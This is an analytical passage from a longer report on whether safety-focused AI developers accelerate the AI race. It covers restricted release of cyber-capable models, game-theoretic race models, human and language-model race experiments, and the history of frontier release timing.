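OpenAI has also kept some of its cyber abilities for defenders. In May it offered GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, in a limited preview open only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Anthropic, by contrast, had withheld a general-purpose model that many people would have wanted for ordinary programming. Withholding a whole model is safer if attackers can get round the safeguards on a public version, but the developer loses sales and everyone else has to do without a useful tool.

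The two companies' policies later became more alike. Anthropic's programme, expanded in October, gives approved security professionals its strongest models with fewer restrictions on what they can ask. OpenAI also runs a programme for defenders, and Calif used that programme's tools on PHP. PHP's developers released their fix about eleven weeks after Calif had working exploits, and those eleven weeks are a large part of the head start that defenders could expect.

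Z.ai temporarily restricted GLM-5.3 to selected partners, an approach that Baptista and Chen compare with Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, contrasts this with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article, Z.ai and its partners evaluated the model for two weeks. In Anthropic's figures, a serious flaw also took two weeks to patch on average. Defenders could write some patches in that time, but few users would have installed them before the weights came out.

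### Who is left out, and who profits

Restricted release lets a private company decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described Glasswing at its launch as limited to "a few major technology companies". That description omits the 40 or so smaller organisations on the original list, but the largest firms did come first, and they already had the most security staff.

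Anthropic replies that protecting widely used software protects everyone who depends on it. It estimates that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Those partners included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which it had mostly missed in April. This is a good reason to begin with such organisations, but doing so helps a small hospital less if no partner maintains its software or it has nobody to install the updates.

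Anthropic initially misdirected its funding, offering 25 times as much in credits for its own model as in cash for open-source security. The scarcer resource soon turned out to be people's time to check and repair flaws. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*) and made Mythos 5 available through Claude Security.

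Independent security researchers complain instead that safeguards against misuse can block their work, because they build exploits too. Anthropic lets them apply for exemptions. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, far more than the roughly 200 organisations in the programme. Vetting also doesn't stop attackers who use GLM-5.2 or its successor, so as open-weight models improve, the restrictions increasingly limit people who obey them rather than attackers.

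Warnings about a dangerous model are also good advertising for it. Customers who learn that Mythos Preview is too good at hacking for general release also learn that it is very good at programming. Glasswing's partners will pay for the model once their credits run out. Sceptics got some support from an early check by the security company VulnCheck, which found 40 entries in the public register of software flaws that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one that explicitly named Glasswing.

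That count was bound to be low, because Anthropic was keeping most of its findings secret until maintainers could fix them. In the meantime it published a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from the full report. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the company hasn't rewritten it. By November its findings had 230 entries in the register. Together with AISI's tests and Mozilla's repairs, these entries are good evidence that the danger was real. Anthropic's warning could have been sincere even if the company also welcomed the publicity and profited from it.

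### Not building the model

Anthropic could also have protected people from Mythos Preview by never training it. Its closest reply came in June, when it predicted that many other companies would have models of the same class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. This is the replaceability argument again, and some evidence supports it. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network within weeks, and Z.ai claimed comparable skills in August.

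The evidence is weaker for exploits, where GPT-5.5 was well behind. Without Mythos Preview, models might have become able to build exploits so reliably some months later. Rivals might also have moved more slowly if Anthropic hadn't shown them what was possible. In the meantime, defenders could still have used public models, which were already finding large numbers of flaws and helping companies repair them.

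Anthropic could also have kept using the model without announcing it, as it did for about two months, to search open-source code and report what it found. That would have kept the model from spreading and given rivals less information. But Anthropic could not have searched Apple's or Microsoft's private code by itself, and it was already sending maintainers more reports than they could handle.

If somebody was going to build such a model within a few months, giving it to defenders first was probably better than an ordinary release. Partners that could patch their own software used the head start well. It would have helped open-source software much more if Anthropic and its partners had paid people to review and fix flaws before the model began finding thousands of them.

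## What do race models and experiments predict when a cautious developer joins?

Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic's rivals would have moved without Anthropic. But researchers have built simplified races, using mathematical models and laboratory experiments, where they can add a competitor or make one more careful and see how the others respond. They can use these races to learn what has to be true for a careful newcomer to lower the danger, but not what happened at real companies.

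### A race in which safety costs speed

In the best-known model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

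The range μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is large, the most skilled team usually wins and a team gains little by cutting safety, but if μ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one.

Teams also care who wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. When e is 0, the team is just as happy for a rival to succeed, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

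If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all n teams choose the same level of safety and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research at the time was close to this state, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, because either AI would work with probability s and the team loses e if the working AI belongs to someone else. So it gains ε·s·e/μ. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, and this costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

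s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(n·e)

The probability of disaster is 1 − s. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose risks little by making its own AI less safe.

### Adding a careful third team

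This example uses the paper's rules, though its numbers are not in the paper. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety of 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Adding a third team that behaves like the others lowers safety to 1/3 and raises the risk to 67 per cent. The risk stays at 50 per cent only if enmity (e) falls to 2/3 at the same time, since 1/(3 × 2/3) = 1/2.

A safety organisation would say that it doesn't behave like the others. Suppose, then, that the newcomer insists on complete safety while its two rivals stay at 0.5. It starts with a handicap of 0.5, so it wins only if its capability exceeds each rival's by more than that:

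P(newcomer wins) = ∫ (c − 0.5)² dc, from c = 0.5 to c = 1, = 0.5³/3 = 1/24

The newcomer wins one time in 24, and the risk falls from 50 to 48 per cent.

Even this small gain disappears if the rivals respond. The newcomer occasionally beats them, so each has a slightly lower chance of winning and slightly less reason to be careful. The table shows the result once both rivals have adjusted, for newcomers that commit to different levels of safety.

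| Third team | Rivals' safety | Newcomer's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – | 50.0% |
| Behaves like the others | 0.33 | 33% | 66.7% |
| Always chooses safety of 0.6 | 0.41 | 18% | 55.5% |
| Always chooses safety of 0.8 | 0.45 | 9% | 51.4% |
| Always chooses complete safety | 0.48 | 4% | 49.9% |

In the model, whether a careful newcomer helps depends on whether it adds a team to the race or takes another team's place. Adding a perfectly safe third team to a two-team race barely changes the risk, and adding one that is merely safer than its rivals increases it. Replacing an ordinary third team with a careful one lowers the risk by up to 17 percentage points. The model therefore supports the replaceability argument only if someone else would otherwise have become the third competitor.

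Under other assumptions, a cautious newcomer can increase the risk. If skill matters twice as much (μ = 2), two teams on their own would both choose complete safety. Adding a perfectly safe third team would raise the risk from zero to about 18 per cent, only because each of the other two would have less to lose.

Enmity is the variable a newcomer might hope to change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A company founded by people who left a rival over disagreements about safety could easily raise it instead. But rivals might mind less about losing to a developer they trusted to use powerful AI well.

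### Knowing who is ahead

In this model, teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams face a 50 per cent risk if neither knows any team's capability. The risk is 67 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and it is the same if both teams know both capabilities. With three teams, the risk rises from 67 per cent with no knowledge of capabilities to 75 per cent in either of the other cases.

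A team that learns it is weak can see that it will win only by taking risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader also takes risks whenever the next team is close behind. It is always safest for teams to know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. But when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, making all capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

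Another ordinary team makes the race safer only when each team knows its own skill but not the others', and skill matters enough that only weak teams cut safety. Adding teams then makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

This result is awkward for evaluators. The public learns how dangerous models are becoming from METR's time horizons and the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, but each developer also learns from them how far behind it is. However, the teams in this model choose their level of safety only once and can't react to one another. In a more recent model where teams can react, information has a different effect.

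### How much of the hurry comes from competition

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to separate the reasons AI companies might go too fast. Gan considers a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. It uses 5 per cent for safety and the rest to serve customers.

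A slower company reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer with models that are already dangerous. In Gan's main case, the extra knowledge matters more, so delay reduces the danger. A catastrophe at any company ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, they compete for a commercial prize, and every month of head start improves a company's odds of winning.

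Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total danger. A company in the race accepts the delay only if

V ≥ N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of companies, r is how much less they value a reward that comes a month later, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain. If one rule bound all the companies and served their joint interest, they would accept the delay whenever V ≥ r.

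Gan's main case has three companies, with r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the hurdle. Another 0.5 points arise because each company ignores the danger it creates for the other two, and competition for the prize adds 7.5. The total of 8.25 points is about 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
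|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

How much of the extra risk the prize explains depends on the order in which changes are made. Removing the prize first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule. If each company first had to count all the danger its own research causes, the risk would already fall to 33 per cent, and removing the prize afterwards would close only 39 per cent of the original gap. Gan therefore also reports an average of the two orders, which is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent in a milder scenario where racing carries a 25 per cent risk.

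None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability. Because the model assumes a hurried race and calculates how strong the competition would have to be to explain it, it doesn't show that competition causes the hurry.

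If one careful company among the three cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the level a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction expected if the rule bound all three. If the careful company cuts its research to 10 per cent instead, the risk falls only to 68 per cent.

A small act of restraint could make rivals speed up. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each company would keep anyway, and speed up if it is comparatively small. The model's main case lies exactly on the boundary between the two. Nobody has measured the size of the prize, so it is unclear which way rivals would respond.

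Gan doesn't model a careful newcomer, but the results give a rough idea of its effect. Two racing companies face a risk of 53 per cent. An ordinary third company raises this to 75 per cent, and one that does hardly any capability research raises it to 57 per cent. This comparison understates the risk that the careful company adds, because Gan divides a fixed total danger among the companies, so an almost idle one reduces the danger from the others. The pattern still matches the older model, in which a careful third competitor is much better than an ordinary one but not better than having no third competitor.

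A safety organisation might do more good by giving its rivals better safety methods. Gan considers what happens if the same research effort produces 25 per cent more safety knowledge. If the companies kept to the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they respond to the better safety methods by raising their capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent and about a quarter of the benefit is lost.

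Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if all of them published every advance in capability immediately, because then nobody could get ahead. The result depends on every company doing this, so it doesn't apply to a single safety organisation that publishes while its rivals keep their advances private. It therefore seems compatible with the usual advice to keep such advances secret.

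### Dividing the industry, or slowing it together

In Gan's model, every new company brings its own computing power. Real new companies partly divide up existing resources, as Anthropic did when its founders left OpenAI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In this model, when more firms divide the same total, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster once a firm builds it.

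They also find a critical market size beyond which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI would on average be bad for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI more dangerous on one side of that critical size and less dangerous on the other. If a safety organisation attracts new investors, the effect of the extra money on safety would therefore depend on how crowded the industry already was.

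Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list only one kind of entry among helpful policies, "cautious public entry", which can improve welfare in some circumstances. A private safety organisation can't assume that this result applies to it, because it usually needs to win customers to survive, while a careful developer with public funding wouldn't.

In all these models, developers gain from speed in a contest that somebody eventually wins. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask instead whether two companies that care only about profit might voluntarily hold back. Each can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Society's ability to keep AI safe improves at a steady rate g, slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of what society can keep safe, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

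Suppose both companies are exactly at the safe level. If they keep pace with it, their profits grow more slowly than if they race. Keeping pace is worth at least as much to them as racing only if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ summarises the risk from racing, α is how much a company's own progress raises its profits and β is how much its rival's progress lowers them. For example, if profits would grow by 20 per cent a year in a race and safety improves at half of full speed, keeping pace gives up 10 points of growth. The companies would prefer it only if racing carried a risk of at least 10 per cent a year.

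When the danger is low, the companies race. When it is high, each does better by pacing itself, whatever it expects the other to do. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, and a company that expects its rival to race will race too. Faster progress in safety makes restraint more likely, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

This model has only two companies, so it can't show what happens when a third joins. It does suggest that, in the middle range, a company with a convincing record of caution could lead its rival to expect restraint, which would make restraint in the rival's own interest. Fudenberg and Koh note that a company that also counted the harm to everyone else would be readier to hold back. If the rival thinks the danger is low, though, it will race regardless of the other company's reputation or intentions.

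Restraint is easier to sustain when companies know about each other's progress. If they can hide their newest models for a while, one of them can build up a lead before the other notices. Evaluators who report on a developer's unreleased models could shorten that delay. In Armstrong's model, information has the opposite effect because the teams cannot watch and respond to one another. Publishing what developers can do is therefore more likely to help if they have some arrangement to hold back, and more likely to hurt if they learn only that the race is close.

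In models of races between states, a careful company, or even a careful national industry, has little effect unless the other country also slows down. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a foreign competitor and finds that a country whose companies slow down to the 0.06 per cent of the common rule loses its lead after about 13.6 months. The companies can keep the lead by spending at least 0.85 per cent, but the global probability of catastrophe is then 72 per cent, because the foreign competitor is racing too. Tan's *The Suicide Region* treats the United States and China as investors who would normally wait under such uncertainty, but who hurry because each fears the other will move first.

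### Two people in a race

Models assume that people calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved them 1.5.

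Unsafe also paid more in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

Only winners could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different pairs.

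The table shows what players did from the second round onwards and what two players would earn on average if both always made the same choice. These earnings follow from the rules for a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Each earns if both always play Safe | Each earns if both always play Unsafe | Choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64% |
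| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They found no difference, although two reckless players stood to lose far more at the higher risk. People who chose riskier gambles in a separate task were also no more likely to play Unsafe. In a 10 per cent version added later, people played Unsafe more often, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

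Their main conclusions come from looking for patterns afterwards in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern is that players tended to copy their opponent's last move. If a player had just played Safe and would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe next, that chance rises to an estimated 65 per cent or so when the opponent had just played Unsafe.

The effect named in the title is weaker. If both had just played Safe, the same player would choose Unsafe about 57 per cent of the time when one step behind. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and only if the analysis includes how each player began the race. After a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. One difficulty is that choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so the effects of position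 and temperament are hard to separate.

Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people reckless. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster would harm people outside the race. A person playing online for a few pounds has little in common with an executive who answers to a board and investors. Still, players responded in kind to their rivals, which is mildly encouraging for a careful developer because it suggests that visible caution may lead a rival to be cautious too.

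### The same race between language models

In a later study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player version of the game and compared their first five rounds with the human data. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. Three Gemini models chose it more often, at 73 to 83 per cent, and the other four models chose it less often: GPT-5.4-nano at 54 per cent, Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and GPT-5-nano at 17 per cent.

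Some models had simple policies. Claude Opus 5, for example, played Unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and hardly ever when it was 90 per cent, so it followed the pay-offs more closely than people had. Each model tended to repeat a narrow range of play, without the wide variation seen among people.

The study also included races with three to five players, the closest any of this experimental work comes to testing an extra competitor. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. The rates show no clear trend, and Pham and colleagues warn that the pay-offs and prompt length changed along with the number of players.

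In its ordinary setting, GPT-5-nano played more riskily when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent in the lead. When the researchers told it to act as a risk-taking executive, the order reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time in last place and 63 per cent in the lead. Across the models tested with such instructions, switching from the most cautious character to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any effect of position.

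It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same game. It stated the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but gave the correct effect of a move only 22 per cent of the time. These results are better evidence about prompting language models than about competing companies, and they neither confirm nor refute the human findings.

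### When the careful developer is in front

A safety organisation that takes the lead can decide how carefully to build the most powerful AI model, but it also puts every other developer behind. Armstrong's model shows how much freedom the leader has when all capabilities are public.

Let the leader be ahead by Δ and choose safety s. The team behind can win only by choosing a safety below s − Δ. If it does, its AI succeeds with a probability just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)·s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s·e is greater than Δ, and the safest the leader can be without losing is

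s = Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If its rival minds losing half as much, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6. A leader whose rivals trust it can therefore be much more careful than an equally capable leader whose rivals fear it, because trusting rivals have less reason to overtake it.

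The paper doesn't discuss what happens under the same rules if the leader chooses complete safety and accepts that it will lose. If there is only one rival, it can win with a safety level just under 0.7, and the risk falls from 70 to 30 per cent. A leader can therefore make the race safer by giving it up, because the rival no longer has to cut safety so far to win.

But suppose a third team is only 0.1 behind the second. Once the leader steps aside, those two compete, and the winner can maintain a safety level of only 0.1, which raises the risk to 90 per cent. Stepping aside helps only if the next developer is well ahead of the one behind it. The leading AI companies have often been within months of one another, which makes the second case look more realistic, though a close race reduces caution less than the model predicts.

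In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is high enough, the leader may also race to a certain distance above the safe level and then pause, even though its rival keeps going. It resumes when its rival or society's safety work has caught up. A lead is useful here because it lets the leader wait. The pause doesn't remove all the danger, however, because the models the leader has already built remain ahead of what anyone can make safe.

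In the human experiment, players reacted more clearly to an opponent's last move than to being behind. If developers behave even somewhat like these players, a company that takes the lead by visibly cutting corners may provoke more recklessness than one that takes it carefully. The experiment was an online game, so we can't tell from it whether the difference would be large or negligible among real developers.

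### What the models leave out

In all these models, safety is either a cost or something the companies can't influence. Companies in the models can't learn safety methods from each other or win customers by being safer, yet these are the main ways Anthropic expects to start a race to the top.

Both can be added to Armstrong's model in a simple way. Suppose complete safety costs a team k points of its score instead of 1. The equilibrium becomes

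s = μ/(n·e·k)

With three ordinary teams and μ = e = 1, the risk returns to the 50 per cent of the two-team race if k falls to 2/3. So if a newcomer's methods cut the speed every team loses to safety by a third, they would offset the risk added by its arrival, and larger cuts would make the race safer than before. Customers who prefer safe products would have a similar effect, because extra sales would make up for some of the lost speed.

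How far k could fall depends on how real companies and their customers behave. Customers will pay to avoid a model that makes things up or deletes their files, because they notice when this happens. They can't easily tell whether a model would help cause a catastrophe once in a million uses, so the market probably rewards preventing everyday failures much more than preventing rare catastrophes. Rivals may also decline to copy a safety method that slows them down, even if it is free.

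Some of the models include regulation. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that regulating firms' resources can improve welfare in some circumstances. Gan's model includes a common rule, but does not explain how it comes about. A safety organisation might hope to bring about such a rule, and may think governments will listen only if it stays at the frontier. Gan's figures give an idea of how much influence would justify staying. A company that slows down alone achieves 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve. If the rule has no chance without the company at the frontier, staying is better only if it gives the rule more than a 27 per cent chance of coming into force in time. If the rule would still have a 20 per cent chance after the company slowed down, staying would have to raise that chance to about 42 per cent.

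## Have safety organisations made their rivals move faster?

Theoretical models of the race can show that a careful newcomer might speed up its rivals, but finding out whether one did requires looking at the history of real companies. A developer can speed up its rivals by proving that a method works, by releasing a product that threatens their business, by drawing money and staff into the field, or by offering an AI model whose answers they can use to train their own.

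It is usually easy to establish which developer acted first, but harder to establish whether that caused a rival to act. Training and testing a frontier model takes months, so a rival that releases one three weeks after Anthropic does can't have built it in response, though it may have chosen the release date for that reason. The best evidence of cause is a decision that someone inside the rival company wrote down or remembers.

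### OpenAI, Google and ChatGPT

OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google. The Barrington Hills Observer (2023) reports that founders of AI companies claimed that only they had the morals and skill to keep AI from endangering humanity. It argues that each split between them increased competition, which made the companies work faster.

OpenAI's later work supports this. Its staff made the scaling laws precise, trained GPT-3 and turned RLHF into a practical method, and other developers built on all of it. But Google's researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind these models, in 2017, and Google had far more money than OpenAI. By 2021 it had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it kept from the public. Google could probably have built something like ChatGPT by itself. It is less clear whether Google would have released it, since a chatbot that makes things up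 could embarrass a search company.

Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The company released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023 and merged its two AI research groups soon afterwards. In an interview that year, Amodei said that Google's reaction might matter ten times as much as anything else in the sudden acceleration. There is a strong case that ChatGPT caused Google to move faster, because Google had held back a similar product until a competitor released one.

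ChatGPT's effect on Google's research is harder to see than its effect on Google's products. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google first had the highest score in March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT came out.

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had finished training the first Claude by the summer of 2022. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Amodei decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected he had been right, "but it's not totally clear-cut". In February 2026 he called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

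A later Reuters investigation, reprinted in Daily Sabah as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), complicates the story. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to get a chat assistant ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

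If this account is right, the rumours brought ChatGPT's release forward by about three and a half months. Anthropic had avoided the pressure that releasing Claude would have put on OpenAI, but building it still created some, because Altman reacted to a product he expected but had not seen.

Whether Anthropic delayed or hastened the boom then depends on the counterfactual. The boom might have begun about three months earlier if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer, and three and a half months later if it had never built Claude. Both figures assume that the public would have taken to either chatbot at once, which is doubtful for one from an unknown start-up.

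The Reuters account has weaknesses. Its sources are anonymous and were recalling events more than three years old. A launch that officials considered "at one point" is not a firm plan, and OpenAI might have changed the date for other reasons. Its co-founder John Schulman was already working on a chat interface, so the staff had something to build on. The Barrington Hills Observer adds that OpenAI called ChatGPT a "low key research preview" and did not expect its success. That fits a hurried launch, but it also suggests few people at OpenAI thought they were starting a race.

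Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, compared with a world in which the public first took notice of language models at GPT-4. That world is close to one in which OpenAI waited until March. If he is right, the rumours of Claude may have brought powerful AI forward by a few weeks at most.

### Money, staff and the 2023 pitch deck

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck that Anthropic was showing to investors. In it, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. Critics took this as proof that a company founded on safety had joined the race.

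The deck is good evidence of what Anthropic told investors, but weaker evidence of what it intended, because start-ups usually exaggerate when they raise money. Anthropic may also have meant that new companies could not catch up, rather than that it would leave OpenAI behind. The deck is even weaker evidence that Anthropic made its rivals move faster. OpenAI's managers could have read the report, but nobody has shown that they changed their plans because of it.

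The money itself probably mattered more. Perrigo reports that by mid-2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion from investors including Amazon and Google. Those two companies would probably have spent some of their share on their own models anyway, and the rest on things like warehouses or advertising. Only the rest added to total spending on AI, and its size is unknown.

Some of Anthropic's earliest funding came from people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful measurement and took the dangers of AI seriously early on. They included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their money may have added to the total invested in AI, since they might never have backed an ordinary AI company, but Anthropic's founders had just led the work on GPT-3 and could probably have raised the same amount from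 ordinary investors.

Seven more OpenAI employees soon followed Anthropic's founders to the new company. The departures may have slowed OpenAI at first, because it lost much of the team behind its best model. Later, both companies were hiring and training people for the same work, and by 2024 Anthropic employed about 500 people.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the directors spoke briefly with Amodei about merging OpenAI and Anthropic under his leadership, according to Daily Sabah. A merger would have removed a competitor from the race, one of the remedies Armstrong and colleagues suggest. The directors soon dropped the idea, and news of it infuriated many OpenAI employees.

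### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, and by some measures it was the best publicly available model. People who worked on AI safety argued about the release for weeks, partly because some believed Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier.

The critics mainly worried that OpenAI would release its next model sooner. To release it three months sooner, for example, OpenAI would have to spend less time on training, fine-tuning, safety testing or product development. It would need the training and fine-tuning to beat Claude 3, so safety testing was an obvious place to cut.

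Defenders answered that Claude 3 was only about as good as GPT-4, which was a year old. OpenAI presumably had something better in development and had little reason to panic. Google had also announced results for its competing model Gemini Ultra some months earlier, so Anthropic was not the only source of pressure.

Epoch AI's index supports the defenders on how far Claude 3 advanced the frontier. It gives Claude 3 Opus, the strongest version, 126.5 points and GPT-4 126.2, which is practically a tie because each score is uncertain by several points. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 0.3 points is about a week's progress.

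OpenAI's next releases are less conclusive. An updated GPT-4 Turbo regained the top score within six weeks, and GPT-4o improved on it in May 2024. OpenAI may have timed these releases to answer Claude 3, or may already have planned them. Its next major model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, 17 months after Claude 3. It would probably have come out sooner if Anthropic's release had made OpenAI rush it.

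Later in 2024, OpenAI influenced Anthropic instead. In September OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Three people told Reuters that Amodei redirected Anthropic's researchers to such models around the end of the year, after seeing OpenAI's early success. This is the clearest example of one developer showing another that a method works. The method was a large advance: progress since then has been 14 points a year, compared with about 6 for models that do not reason in this way.

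### Who has set the records

The index also shows how often each company has set a new record. The first row below counts every model that beat the best score from earlier days. The second counts only the best such model from each day, because OpenAI often releases a model and a more expensive "Pro" version on the same day, and both may beat the old record. Both rows run from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

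| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model that beat the earlier record | 19 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| Only the best model of each day | 14 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

By a slightly different count, Anthropic set five of the 26 records, but that count mixes two editions of the index. Epoch AI recalculates old scores whenever new results come in. In the July 2026 edition, Claude Opus 4.6 beat the earlier record, while Claude Fable 5 fell 0.3 points short of GPT-5.5 Pro. In the September edition, Fable 5 set a record and Opus 4.6 did not. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks.

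The three companies that have set every record since GPT-4 all have a stated purpose of making AI safe. No model from Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer ever had the highest score. The leaders have also been close together. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, but after Claude 3 displaced it, the median time at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

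None of this shows who caused the pace. A leader may be hurrying because of the company behind it, and a company that releases many small updates sets more records than one that waits. Some of the most influential models set no record. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It scored three points below OpenAI's best model, but many people called it a "Sputnik moment" for the United States, according to Just Security. Claude Mythos Preview, which worried governments in 2026, is not in the table because Anthropic withheld it from the public.

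The scores do give a lower limit for how far behind the field might be without these three companies. In July 2026 the best model from anyone else was Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 157.3 points. OpenAI had passed that score in March. Without the three companies' models, and with everything else unchanged, the frontier would therefore be a little over four months behind. The real gap would probably be larger, because other developers learn from the leaders' methods and, in Moonshot's case, allegedly from their models' answers.

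### Claude Code, Mythos and the timing of releases

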